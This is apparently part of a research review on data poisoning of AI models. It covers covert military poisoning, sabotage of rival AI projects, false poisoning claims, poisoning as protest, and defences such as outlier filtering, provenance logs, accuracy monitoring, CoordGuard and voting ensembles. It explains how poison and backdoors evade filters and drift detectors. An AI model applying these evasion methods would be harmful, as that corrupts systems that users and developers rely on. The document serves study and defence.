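In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. Conti expects that distrust of targeting software might force an enemy back to slower human decisions, but also writes that the goal is "not indiscriminate malfunction" and treats hidden backdoors as the ideal method. These aims conflict because a backdoor stops being useful once enemy commanders distrust the software.

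Conti admits that adversaries could retaliate, and that the US armed forces are exposed because they use open-source, commercial and foreign data. Conti also admits that an enemy might keep using a corrupted weapon system that still causes destruction. If the system then killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States, especially if it had found signs of interference.

Hershkovitz goes further and writes that even the suspicion of poisoning leads commanders and officials to slow down, overrule automated systems or abandon them. The report cites policy writing for this, including Conti's post, which gives no data on how commanders behave. The trust experiments described earlier didn't study commanders either. People under time pressure tend to follow an AI without checking it, so officers in combat might be harder to put off than office workers.

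### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state might also want to stop a rival from building a powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to destroying data centres. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome.

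Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, that its victim knows who launched it, and that retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI development has no such clear line, because a country can advance in small steps, possibly in secret, and a rival may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are. Sabotage may also fail, because the victim can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. It could even start a war, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

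In a reply below their article, a defender of the paper proposed a workable line, the point at which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Such a project would probably take months, so rivals could notice and disrupt it. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a more basic objection. It predicts that mutual sabotage will lead to miscalculation rather than a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

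Poisoned data seems poorly suited to deterrence, because a deterrent has to be visible and dependable. Poison works only if the developer misses it, and a state that announces its ability to poison a rival's data gives the rival a reason to check. Poison on the open web would also reach the saboteur's own developers, who collect the same pages. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related proposal for an international agreement, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. That proposal assumes that states can detect dangerous progress and reliably interrupt it, but no public poisoning campaign has come close to interrupting AI development so far.

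Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the adversary's side would offer the greatest chance of success but also the greatest risk. The ByteDance intern showed that one person with access can disrupt training. This kind of sabotage doesn't depend on public trust, since the public may never see the model. It could still create distrust inside the project, for example if engineers who found one corrupted dataset felt they had to discard a sound model too.

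### Claiming a poisoning that never happened

In the example above, users lost 4.5 points when reliance fell to 60%, even though the AI's accuracy had not changed. In principle, an attacker could cause that loss just by announcing that the AI's data is poisoned. The developer would struggle to disprove the claim, because nobody can check every document in a web-scale training set, and many developers keep the contents secret.

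Propagandists already make claims they can't support. RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive* (2016) describes how Russian outlets make inconsistent claims to see which ones different audiences will accept. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over Ukraine in 2014, they gave contradictory explanations. A campaign against a chatbot could similarly blame foreign spies for corrupting its data one week and disgruntled staff the next. According to RAND, familiar messages can become more persuasive over time, even to people who once recognised them as false, so some people might come to believe the claims despite the developer's denials. But RAND describes outlets looking for a story people will believe, not trying to make them doubt everything.

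People can also benefit from doubt by dismissing true reports as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Political scientists tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then saw a statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. Politicians kept more support by falsely denying the story than by apologizing or staying silent, but mostly when participants had read about the scandal rather than watched a video of it.

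These experiments give limited support to the idea that false claims of poisoning would work. The politicians benefited, but participants' belief in the scandals didn't consistently fall, and their trust in the media hardly changed. A saboteur needs people to lose trust in a source, and the researchers mostly didn't find that effect.

A real failure would make a false claim of wider corruption more convincing. For example, an attacker could plant one absurd answer in a search engine's AI summary, publicise it, and then allege that the whole model is corrupt. Careless reporting can have a similar effect without any attacker. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), by three researchers at Monash University in Australia, says that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of AI models of any size. It doesn't mention that the models in the experiment behind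 that figure produced gibberish only after a trigger phrase.

Once people consider poisoning plausible, it can serve as an excuse. A company could blame saboteurs for its model's ordinary mistakes, and an official could dismiss an AI system's accurate warning about fraud by saying someone had tampered with its data.

### The case for poisoning as protest

Many artists and website owners defend poisoning on the grounds that they never agreed to let companies train on their work and don't expect a request to stop to be enough. In their view, poisoning harms only those who take the work against the owner's wishes. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. In Bailey's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, a website owner predicts that blocking will eventually fail because unknown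 services will keep finding ways round it. Bailey proposes a "Luddite approach" instead, arguing that the Luddites' protest against machines that devalued skilled work was calculated. An article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre, also presents poisoned images as a possible response to companies that intrude on artists' moral rights.

Another argument is that the public has bargaining power over AI companies because they depend on its data, which people can withhold or spoil. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes three tactics that Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues proposed. In a data strike, people delete their data or leave a platform. In data poisoning, they supply meaningless or harmful data, for example with AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advert to confuse Google's profile of the user.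 They can also pressure a company without making any product worse by giving useful data to its competitor.

Bargaining requires a demand and someone who can call off the action once the company meets it, as a union can with a strike. Poison Fountain's operators are anonymous and, according to Futurism, don't think regulation alone is the answer. A company could hardly negotiate with them, so the leverage argument supports an organised campaign by artists better than it supports Poison Fountain.

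The Monash researchers defend poisoning as civil disobedience. They compare it to the Montgomery bus boycott and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. They accept that it may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain, but cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They think poisoning could be justified if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval and the protesters are trying to prevent serious harm, such as mass unemployment.

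Rawls also held that civil disobedience must be public and that protesters should accept the legal consequences. A website owner who openly announces that the site feeds false pages to crawlers comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but anonymous employees who secretly corrupted their own company's data would not.

### The case against it

Opponents reply that poisoning hurts the wrong people. TechRadar argues that the greatest danger is to systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks than commercial chatbots do. The Monash researchers concede that because people trust AI too much, they may keep following a corrupted system, and the protest could then add to the harms it opposes. The experiment with convincing explanations supports this worry, since participants trusted wrong medical answers slightly more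 than right ones.

In *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay on these tools, Wilkowski (2026) is sceptical for different reasons. Attacks on individual users reach few people, and companies respond by updating their safeguards. Tools that protect artists' pictures can give a false sense of security, because the artist must commit to one form of protection while a copier can try many ways round it, such as resizing the picture. Wilkowski concludes that an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least some of its most critical applications. Failures do the most harm in those applications, so TechRadar's objection would apply most strongly to protesters who found a method that worked.

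False material can also damage the public record, because people and other software use the same sources as AI tools. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI systems that carry out research, using false data planted for them to find. The data corrupted the result in about half of 450 runs and partly corrupted it in another 10%. Much of the systems' apparent resistance came from never finding the planted data, rather than from recognising that it was false. Some of Poison Fountain's pages are already in Common Crawl, which academic researchers use as well as AI companies. This weakens the defence its supporters can offer, that only crawlers see the pages.

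Poisoning might also strengthen the companies that activists most want to weaken. If the public web became less dependable, large companies could turn to licensed archives, data from their own users and bigger filtering teams. Universities and small developers, which depend on open collections such as FineWeb, would have fewer alternatives. Nobody has measured this effect, and producing it would take far more poison than researchers have found so far.

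Ordinary supporters of AI seem less troubled by the ethics. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in pro-AI Reddit communities that criticised cloaking, poisoning or tarpit tools. Six questioned whether the tools worked, two said artists were free to use them, and none objected to them in principle.

### How users and developers respond

People who give up on one AI tool can switch to another instead of going back to working alone. In the example, if they switched to a rival product that is right 94% of the time and followed it as often as they followed the old one, they would make the right decision in 92.6% of cases. Their accuracy would fall by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if they worked alone. A saboteur who wants the larger loss has to discredit several products at once or choose a target with no good substitute, such as a hospital's only diagnostic system.

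Visible errors also alert the owner, who can remove bad documents, filter new data more strictly or return to an earlier model. DuckDuckGo corrected its false answer about the president's death. After a repair, the attacker benefits only while people still distrust the system. In the bird experiment, errors on easy pictures still affected how much people relied on the AI after the errors stopped, but in the flood experiment people's use of the advice recovered.

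Repairs still harm the developer, because stricter filters discard good data along with bad, and staff who look for poisoned data can't spend that time improving the product. An attacker with very little money might be satisfied with that harm, even if no user noticed a problem.

Governments can reduce a saboteur's gains by not depending too heavily on one AI system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the whole network of systems and suppliers more resilient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country should judge AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a slightly less accurate system that people can keep using during an attack may be better than a more accurate one that they have to switch off.

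### When steering pays better

A patient attacker who wants a particular outcome will usually do better by steering a model than by discrediting it. In the example, a hidden one-point fall in accuracy does as much total harm as a 30-point fall in reliance if the fall in accuracy lasts five times as long, which is plausible when nobody is looking for it. Hershkovitz notes that poisoned forecasts for military supplies or maintenance can pass for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

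Steering also lets the attacker choose which errors occur. A company profits each time a chatbot wrongly recommends its product, and an army benefits if the enemy's software fails to recognise its vehicles. Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a trigger, so the attacker can prepare it long before it is useful.

Attacking trust makes more sense than steering users through the tool's answers for someone who expects to lose access soon, or who only needs to disrupt a short period such as a battle or an election. It also suits an attacker who can get false material into a system but can't control what the system does with it. An attacker who can do both has a reason to steer users first, because they can still damage trust later by revealing the poisoning, but they can't steer people who have already stopped using the tool.

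## Detecting degradation and telling sabotage from ordinary failure

An owner can look for poisoning in the incoming data, during training, in the finished model, in the document collection and in how users behave. These checks are better at showing that something is wrong than at showing why. Models get worse for ordinary reasons too, so an owner who finds a decline still has to work out whether someone caused it on purpose.

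### Removing unusual data

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried to get past five filters that discard outliers before training. Each removed the 5% of examples in each class that looked most unusual by one of these measures:

- distance from the average of the class
- distance from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages
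- distance from the nearest other examples
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- poor fit to the main patterns of variation in the data

In one study, none of the older attacks tested got past the filters, but attacks designed to evade the filters did. With 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier trained on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

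Filters that compare an example with its neighbours fail when the attacker bunches the poison together. Suppose a training set has 1,000 genuine emails and 30 nearly identical poisoned ones. Each poisoned email looks normal because it has 29 close neighbours, so the filter throws out about 50 unusual but genuine emails instead. Bunching also helps the poison get past the loss filter, because fitting 30 similar examples reduces the training loss more than fitting one isolated example.

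Bunching the poison together need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two standard kinds of linear classifier, if scattered poison can produce a certain model, the same amount of poison at just two points, one in each class, can produce it too. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and form a convex shape. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add small random differences to the copies.

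Filters that use class averages are harder to fool this way, because 3% poison can't move an average very far. To get past them, the attacker searches only among examples that the filter would accept. The attacker can also choose a bad model first and then look for poison that this model fits well. The finished model has a low loss on such poison, so discarding high-loss examples doesn't remove it.

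These attackers had big advantages. They knew the clean data, the training method and even the test set, and they attacked only linear classifiers. A person reading the poisoned emails might also have noticed that the words didn't form sentences. But the weakness extends beyond linear classifiers. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that filters based on a neural network's internal activations also assume that poison lies far from clean data.

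Outlier filters are still useful against attackers who haven't planned for them. Anand (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred bad files can easily escape notice in a large and varied training set. Lowering a language model's general ability probably takes far more files, which gives the developer more chances to find some. However, a filter that checks for the wrong thing can still miss them, as when public pipelines kept most of Poison Fountain's defective code because it looked like ordinary code.

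### Poisoning slowly

Many systems retrain regularly and check new data against recent data. Suppose a filter rejects any reading more than 10% above last week's average. An attacker who raises the readings by 5% a week stays under this limit, because the system retrains on each week's poisoned readings and uses them as the baseline for the next week. After ten weeks the average is 63% higher.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested the poisoning of a traffic anomaly detector, using data from Abilene, a backbone computer network. The detector learned the main patterns in a week's traffic and flagged anything that didn't fit them. An attacker who controlled one node added junk traffic along a route, so that large swings there would become part of the learned pattern and the detector would miss a later flood of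 traffic. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the route for one week raised this to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading the detector reached 50%.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes how attackers can use much less junk traffic by running a somewhat longer campaign. Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a defence in *Antidote* (2009). These experiments focused on hiding one attack. An attacker who wanted administrators to switch the detector off would need to cause false alarms, which Rubinstein and colleagues left to future work in 2008.

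Slow poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on a detector built from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals. The attacker tried to get the detector to accept a harmful signal by feeding it poisoned samples that moved from normal to harmful in small steps. In a test on artificial signals, a large change took more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. For one part of the signal, the attacker couldn't hide any significant change.

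A defender can also compare new data with a trusted sample from a fixed date instead of with last week's data. The ten-week attack above would then set off the filter in its second week, when the readings were 10.25% above the original average. A real change of the same size would also set it off, so somebody has to investigate and update the reference sample by hand.

Owners also commonly check accuracy after every update, but an attacker can plan for that too. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack on an image classifier that learned continuously from a stream of pictures. The attacker first made the model fragile during a preparatory phase, and then a single update cut its accuracy from 82% to 28%. The owner would notice the drop, but the steady scores before it would have given little warning. Testing each update on a copy of the model before release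 would keep the collapse from reaching users.

### Keeping records of where data came from

A developer can check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, instead of judging whether it looks normal. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both checks. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

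It advises developers to keep a log of every change to the data, with each change signed by whoever made it. People can add to the log but not rewrite it. If the database fails a check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. The log would be most useful against an insider, whose changes would leave either a signature or a gap in the record.

For data from outside, the guidance relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. If the file changes, so does its hash. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the NSA says that buying enough expired domains to poison one often costs about $1,000 and in one case as little as $60. If the publisher includes a hash of each original picture, developers can discard any pictures that no longer match.

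Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can make false edits just before an article is copied, leaving editors no time to remove them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends copying articles in a random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it. It doesn't help if the file was false from the start, or if there was never an approved version. Most web pages have no approved version, and Poison Fountain writes a new page for every request. For web crawls, the guidance suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. But it says nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering data on this scale.

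### How many test cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose an owner knows that a model normally gets 95% of cases right. The owner regularly checks a fresh sample and raises the alarm if there are too many errors. The alarm should go off by mistake no more than 5% of the time, and should catch a real decline 80% of the time. If p₀ is the normal accuracy and p₁ the reduced accuracy, the sample size is roughly:

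cases needed = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 150 |
| 93% | About 820 |
| 94% | About 3,100 |
| 94.5% | About 12,000 |

With 820 cases, the owner expects 41 errors and raises the alarm at 52. Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many cases, and each one needs a correct answer to compare with. A saboteur who lowers accuracy by half a point could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, though users probably wouldn't notice the decline either.

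Frequent testing requires more cases per test to keep false alarms rare. An owner who runs this test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that to 5%, each weekly test can have only about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and detecting a fall in accuracy to 93% then takes about 2,000 cases a week.

Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same questions requires fewer questions than testing them on different sets, because the comparison depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, if the old version alone is right on 2.5% of the questions and the new version alone is right on 0.5%, about 460 questions are enough to detect the two-point drop in accuracy.

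The calculation assumes that the test has the same mix of questions as real use. If the damage is all on one topic, as with the visa questions earlier, covering that topic matters more than the size of the test. Ten visa questions would reveal a problem that 12,000 questions on other topics would miss.

### A test set the attacker can't reach

A test drawn from the same web pages as the training data may contain the same poisoned data. A clean test can also miss degradation once it is published. Its answers can end up in the next training set, so the score stays high while the model gets worse at everything else. An attacker can also read the questions and poison topics the test doesn't cover.

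The system's owner needs test questions that people have written or checked against reliable sources, stored where crawlers and most staff can't change them. Cinà and colleagues note that even a company that outsources all its training can test the delivered model on its own data. The test set also needs updating as facts change, and every update gives an attacker another opportunity to corrupt it.

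A good private test is more likely to reveal broad damage than a backdoor, but a backdoor, once discovered, is easier to trace to its cause. If a model writes gibberish whenever it sees one odd phrase, few innocent explanations fit, and the developer can search the training data for that phrase. If a model has become two points less accurate, the drop could have many causes, and the developer has no specific phrase to search for.

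### Planted documents that resemble each other

An attacker who plants enough matching documents can defeat a retrieval system that defends itself by trusting whatever most of its retrieved documents agree on. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted three passages supporting the same false answer for each question. The system retrieved five passages per question, and all three planted passages were among them about 53% of the time, which gave the attacker a majority.

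Their alternative, CoordGuard, treats close agreement between retrieved passages as suspicious. It measures how similar each pair of passages is, giving more weight to pairs whose passages both closely match the question. It then links the pairs that stand out from the rest and scores each linked group by its similarity, relevance and size. One version always removes the highest-scoring group, while another removes it only if its score is unusually high compared with scores for clean questions. The table shows results on factual questions for a system using a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack columns cover questions where the system retrieved at least one planted passage.

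| Defence | Right answers, no attack | Right answers, under attack | Planted answer given, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Trust the majority | 21.6% | 14.9% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removes a group | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, removes only unusual groups | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

CoordGuard is much better at stopping the attacker's answer than at restoring the right one. On questions where the attack had succeeded, the first version corrected 21% of the answers and changed another 61% to a different wrong answer. That defeats an attacker who wants to steer users toward a particular answer, but it does little to stop a saboteur, who only needs the answers to be wrong.

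The filter can also make the system less reliable when there is no attack. Uncorrupted passages about the same fact resemble each other too, and the first version removed at least one passage for about 90% of clean questions. Judging by the table, that version would increase the number of right answers only if more than about three quarters of all questions were under attack. For the more selective version, the threshold is about a fifth. The loss depends on the material, though, and on questions that require combining facts, the first version lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

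An owner could use the score only to raise alarms. At one setting, CoordGuard flagged 51% of attacked questions and about 10% of clean ones. If 100 of every 10,000 questions were under attack, it would flag 51 of those and about 990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. A group of passages that appears in many alarms would deserve more attention than any single alarm.

### Would it catch documents made to disagree?

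A saboteur doesn't need the planted passages to agree. Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard on passages that each gave a different wrong answer, and it still found a suspicious group for 94% of questions, about as often as before. It could detect these passages because it measures how closely they share a subject. The researchers didn't report how often the system then gave the right answer, so it isn't clear how much this would help users.

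A single planted document is harder to catch than several. In a test that held the question and the sound evidence fixed, the attack succeeded 21% of the time with one planted passage, 7% with two and 8% with three. One passage can't form a group by itself, so the most similar group may consist of sound passages, and removing it would help the attacker.

A blocker-document attack needs only one document, as does DEJA, an attack that makes a system's answers vague. Li and colleagues designed CoordGuard for attackers who promote false claims, so it probably offers little protection against either attack. The system's owner would have to examine the answers instead.

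### Refusals, hedges and users' behaviour

Refusals are easy to monitor because counting them doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a system normally declines 3% of questions, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect a rise to 4%, with the same error limits as before. A busy service gets that many questions in minutes. Soft failures take more effort to count because a language model or a person has to judge each answer.

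Neither rate is enough to identify the cause. Refusals also rise when a developer makes a model more cautious or when users start asking about very recent events. Asking the system a fixed set of questions every day rules out the second explanation. If the system answered a question yesterday but declines it today, and the only change is a new document, the owner has strong reason to suspect that document. Tran and colleagues list methods for tracing a failure to its source as a separate stage of defence.

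Users' behaviour can show problems that no test covers. An owner can count how often people reject a suggestion, ask the same question again or stop using the product. But experiments suggest that people mostly notice errors on familiar subjects, so a lack of complaints about medical answers would be weak evidence that the answers are correct. Usage can also fall because of a false rumour of poisoning or the launch of a better competitor. If usage falls but private test scores haven't changed, retraining the model would waste money.

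### Finding out what changed

After confirming a decline, an owner first needs to establish whether the model or the world changed. As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance treats a slow decline as more likely to be natural drift and an abrupt one as more likely to be an attack.

The rule is unreliable for both sabotage and ordinary failure. Slow poisoning is designed to produce gradual change. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) studies attackers who add harmless-looking samples to cause drift, until a detector accepts a real attack as normal. Innocent causes can also produce abrupt change. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which could ruin a model's predictions overnight.

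A more reliable approach is to keep the old model and test set, and to run the old and new models on old and new cases. The invented figures below show patterns an owner might see.

| Cause | Old model, old test | Old model, new cases | New model, old test | New model, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs drifted and the update didn't help | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| The update damaged the model | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
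| The facts changed and the new model learned them | 95% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Poison got into both the training data and the new cases | 95% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

A model that has correctly learned new tax rules and a model that has learned false ones both give answers that conflict with the old test and match the new one. You can tell them apart only by checking a source outside the data, such as the tax office.

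If the update did the damage, the developer can retrain once with the new data and old code, and once with the old data and new code, to tell whether the cause was bad data or a programming mistake. For a large language model, this may be too expensive at full size. For a retrieval system, the test costs little because the owner can run the same model on last month's documents.

### Was it deliberate?

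The web contains a growing amount of careless AI-written text, with invented facts and functions that don't exist. Poison Fountain's pages have the same kinds of errors, so a developer who finds such a page in a training set may not be able to tell from the text alone whether its author was hostile or careless.

Careless text tends to come from many unconnected sites run for traffic or advertising money, and its errors follow no plan. Signs of sabotage include many bad examples from one new account, pages that show crawlers different content than they show people, edits made just before a known collection date, and text that appears optimised to get past a particular filter. Provenance records help because most of these signs concern where the data came from and when.

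How strongly a sign suggests sabotage depends on how often it also appears in innocent cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 unexplained declines are sabotage, and that the decline is abrupt in 80% of the sabotage cases and 30% of the others. That gives 16 abrupt cases of sabotage and 294 innocent ones, so an abrupt decline is sabotage only about 5% of the time. Now suppose that a single new account supplied most of the bad data in half of the sabotage cases but only 1% of the innocent ones. That gives 10 cases of sabotage and about 10 innocent ones, or roughly even odds. If the two signs are independent within each group, finding both raises the chance of sabotage to about 73%. Nobody seems to have published real figures, but sabotage is probably rare enough that ordinary explanations deserve checking first.

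### The cost of a false accusation

If an owner wrongly blames sabotage, engineers look for an intruder while the real fault stays in place. A contractor or volunteer who made an honest mistake may lose their job or reputation. Publicly blaming sabotage can also put customers off a sound product, just as a saboteur's false claim of poisoning might. A group that did nothing may claim credit and attract new supporters. Failing to recognise real sabotage also does harm, because the attacker can use the same route again.

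The earlier rule for deciding when a system should answer also applies to accusations. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the owner should be more than 90% sure before making an accusation. Even together, the two signs did not justify that much confidence.

Repairing a system requires much less certainty about the cause than alleging sabotage does. An owner can quarantine a suspicious batch of data or return to last month's model whether the cause was malice or a broken script, and can truthfully tell users that some bad documents caused wrong answers. The invented news story that fooled DuckDuckGo's search assistant was public, so the company could say that someone had tricked the assistant. A developer whose coding model's score has dropped two points rarely has such evidence.

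## Limiting the damage and recovering from it

An owner can limit the harm from bad data without knowing whether anyone planted it. One way is to design the system so that a few bad examples or documents can't change its answers. If too much gets in, the owner has to find it, undo its effects and persuade people to use the system again.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed dividing a training set into parts and training one model on each. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding or deleting one example can't move any of the others. Every model votes on each question, and the system gives the most common answer.

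Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 70 to 30. One added example affects only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. An attacker therefore needs 20 poisoned examples, each in a different part, to produce a tie. With 19 or fewer, the answer stays the same whatever the examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an addition, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only nine alterations.

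The guarantee also applies to data that may already be poisoned. An owner who sees a 70–30 vote and suspects that somebody planted up to 19 of the training examples can be sure that the answer would have been the same without them. The answer could still be wrong, because most of the models may have made the same mistake. Close votes have much less protection, since five poisoned examples can turn a 55–45 vote into a tie.

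Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on two sets of small images. The last column gives the number of added or deleted training images that the system could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
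| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| Ten kinds of object | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |

For the object images, using more models lowered both accuracy and protection. Each of the 250 models had only about 200 images to learn from, so their votes were more divided and the winning margins shrank. Even the better result protects against only nine corrupted images out of 50,000.

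Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only the labels, because all the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's system classified 89% of the object images correctly, and at least half of its test results could withstand 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that using a few partitions can give stronger guarantees against changed labels than using many, if the individual models are robust.

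Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how voting affects accuracy and speed, using 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network got 52.5% right, three voting networks got 35.9%, and 16 got 18.3%. They used smaller networks as the number grew, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying the 50,000 test pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15. With 16 networks, the guarantee can never cover more than eight poisoned pictures, and the loss of 34 points of accuracy is more damage than most attackers could do.

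Wang and colleagues argue that, if their lethal dose conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models need as little data as possible to learn the task. The heavy losses on hard tasks may therefore be due more to how much data current models need than to a flaw in voting.

Voting can also work better in practice than is guaranteed. In one of Wang and Feizi's tests, a backdoor planted with 32 pictures succeeded 70% of the time against a single network and 23% against 16 voting networks. With 3,843 pictures, it succeeded more than 99% of the time against both. Wang and Feizi attribute the benefit of voting to each network getting only a fraction of the poison, which may be too little for it to learn the backdoor. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoors in language models depend on the absolute number of poisoned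 documents. Voting may help less against attacks that make a model worse at everything, because these seem to depend more on the share of the data that is poisoned. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a random split gives every model about 10% poison.

### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish a guarantee that poison can't change the text at all (stability) from a guarantee that it can't produce a particular harmful text (validity).

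In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model with one billion parameters, each on a separate share of 50,000 examples of choosing software tools. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

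Guarantees for longer text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between chatbot replies. With one poisoned example, a standard vote guaranteed that about the first six tokens of a reply wouldn't change. The guarantee against a chosen unsafe reply covered 20 to 25 tokens. With nine poisoned examples, the first guarantee covered half a token or less, and the second covered about eight or nine tokens.

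A saboteur who will accept any disruption is thus harder to rule out than an attacker who wants one particular reply. However, stability is a stricter standard than reliability, because even a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention names such as Tesla. Voting cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 6% on the worst-affected model. They didn't test whether voting prevents a general decline in quality.

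### Answering from each document separately

A retrieval system can apply the same idea to the documents it finds. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the language model answers the question from each document separately and the system then combines the answers. Because two correct answers may use different words, one version extracts the keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without rereading the documents.

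Suppose someone asks which mountain is highest and the system retrieves ten documents. Nine lead to answers containing the word "Everest", and a planted one leads to "Fuji". With the default settings, a keyword has to appear in at least two of the ten answers, so the system drops "Fuji".

This design should work well against blocker documents and DEJA, which spoil an answer by changing how the model treats the sound documents. The design keeps the model from reading the planted document alongside the others. If a blocker makes the model reply "I don't know", the system ignores that reply and uses the rest. Xiang and colleagues didn't test either attack, but their guarantee covers a planted document whatever its content.

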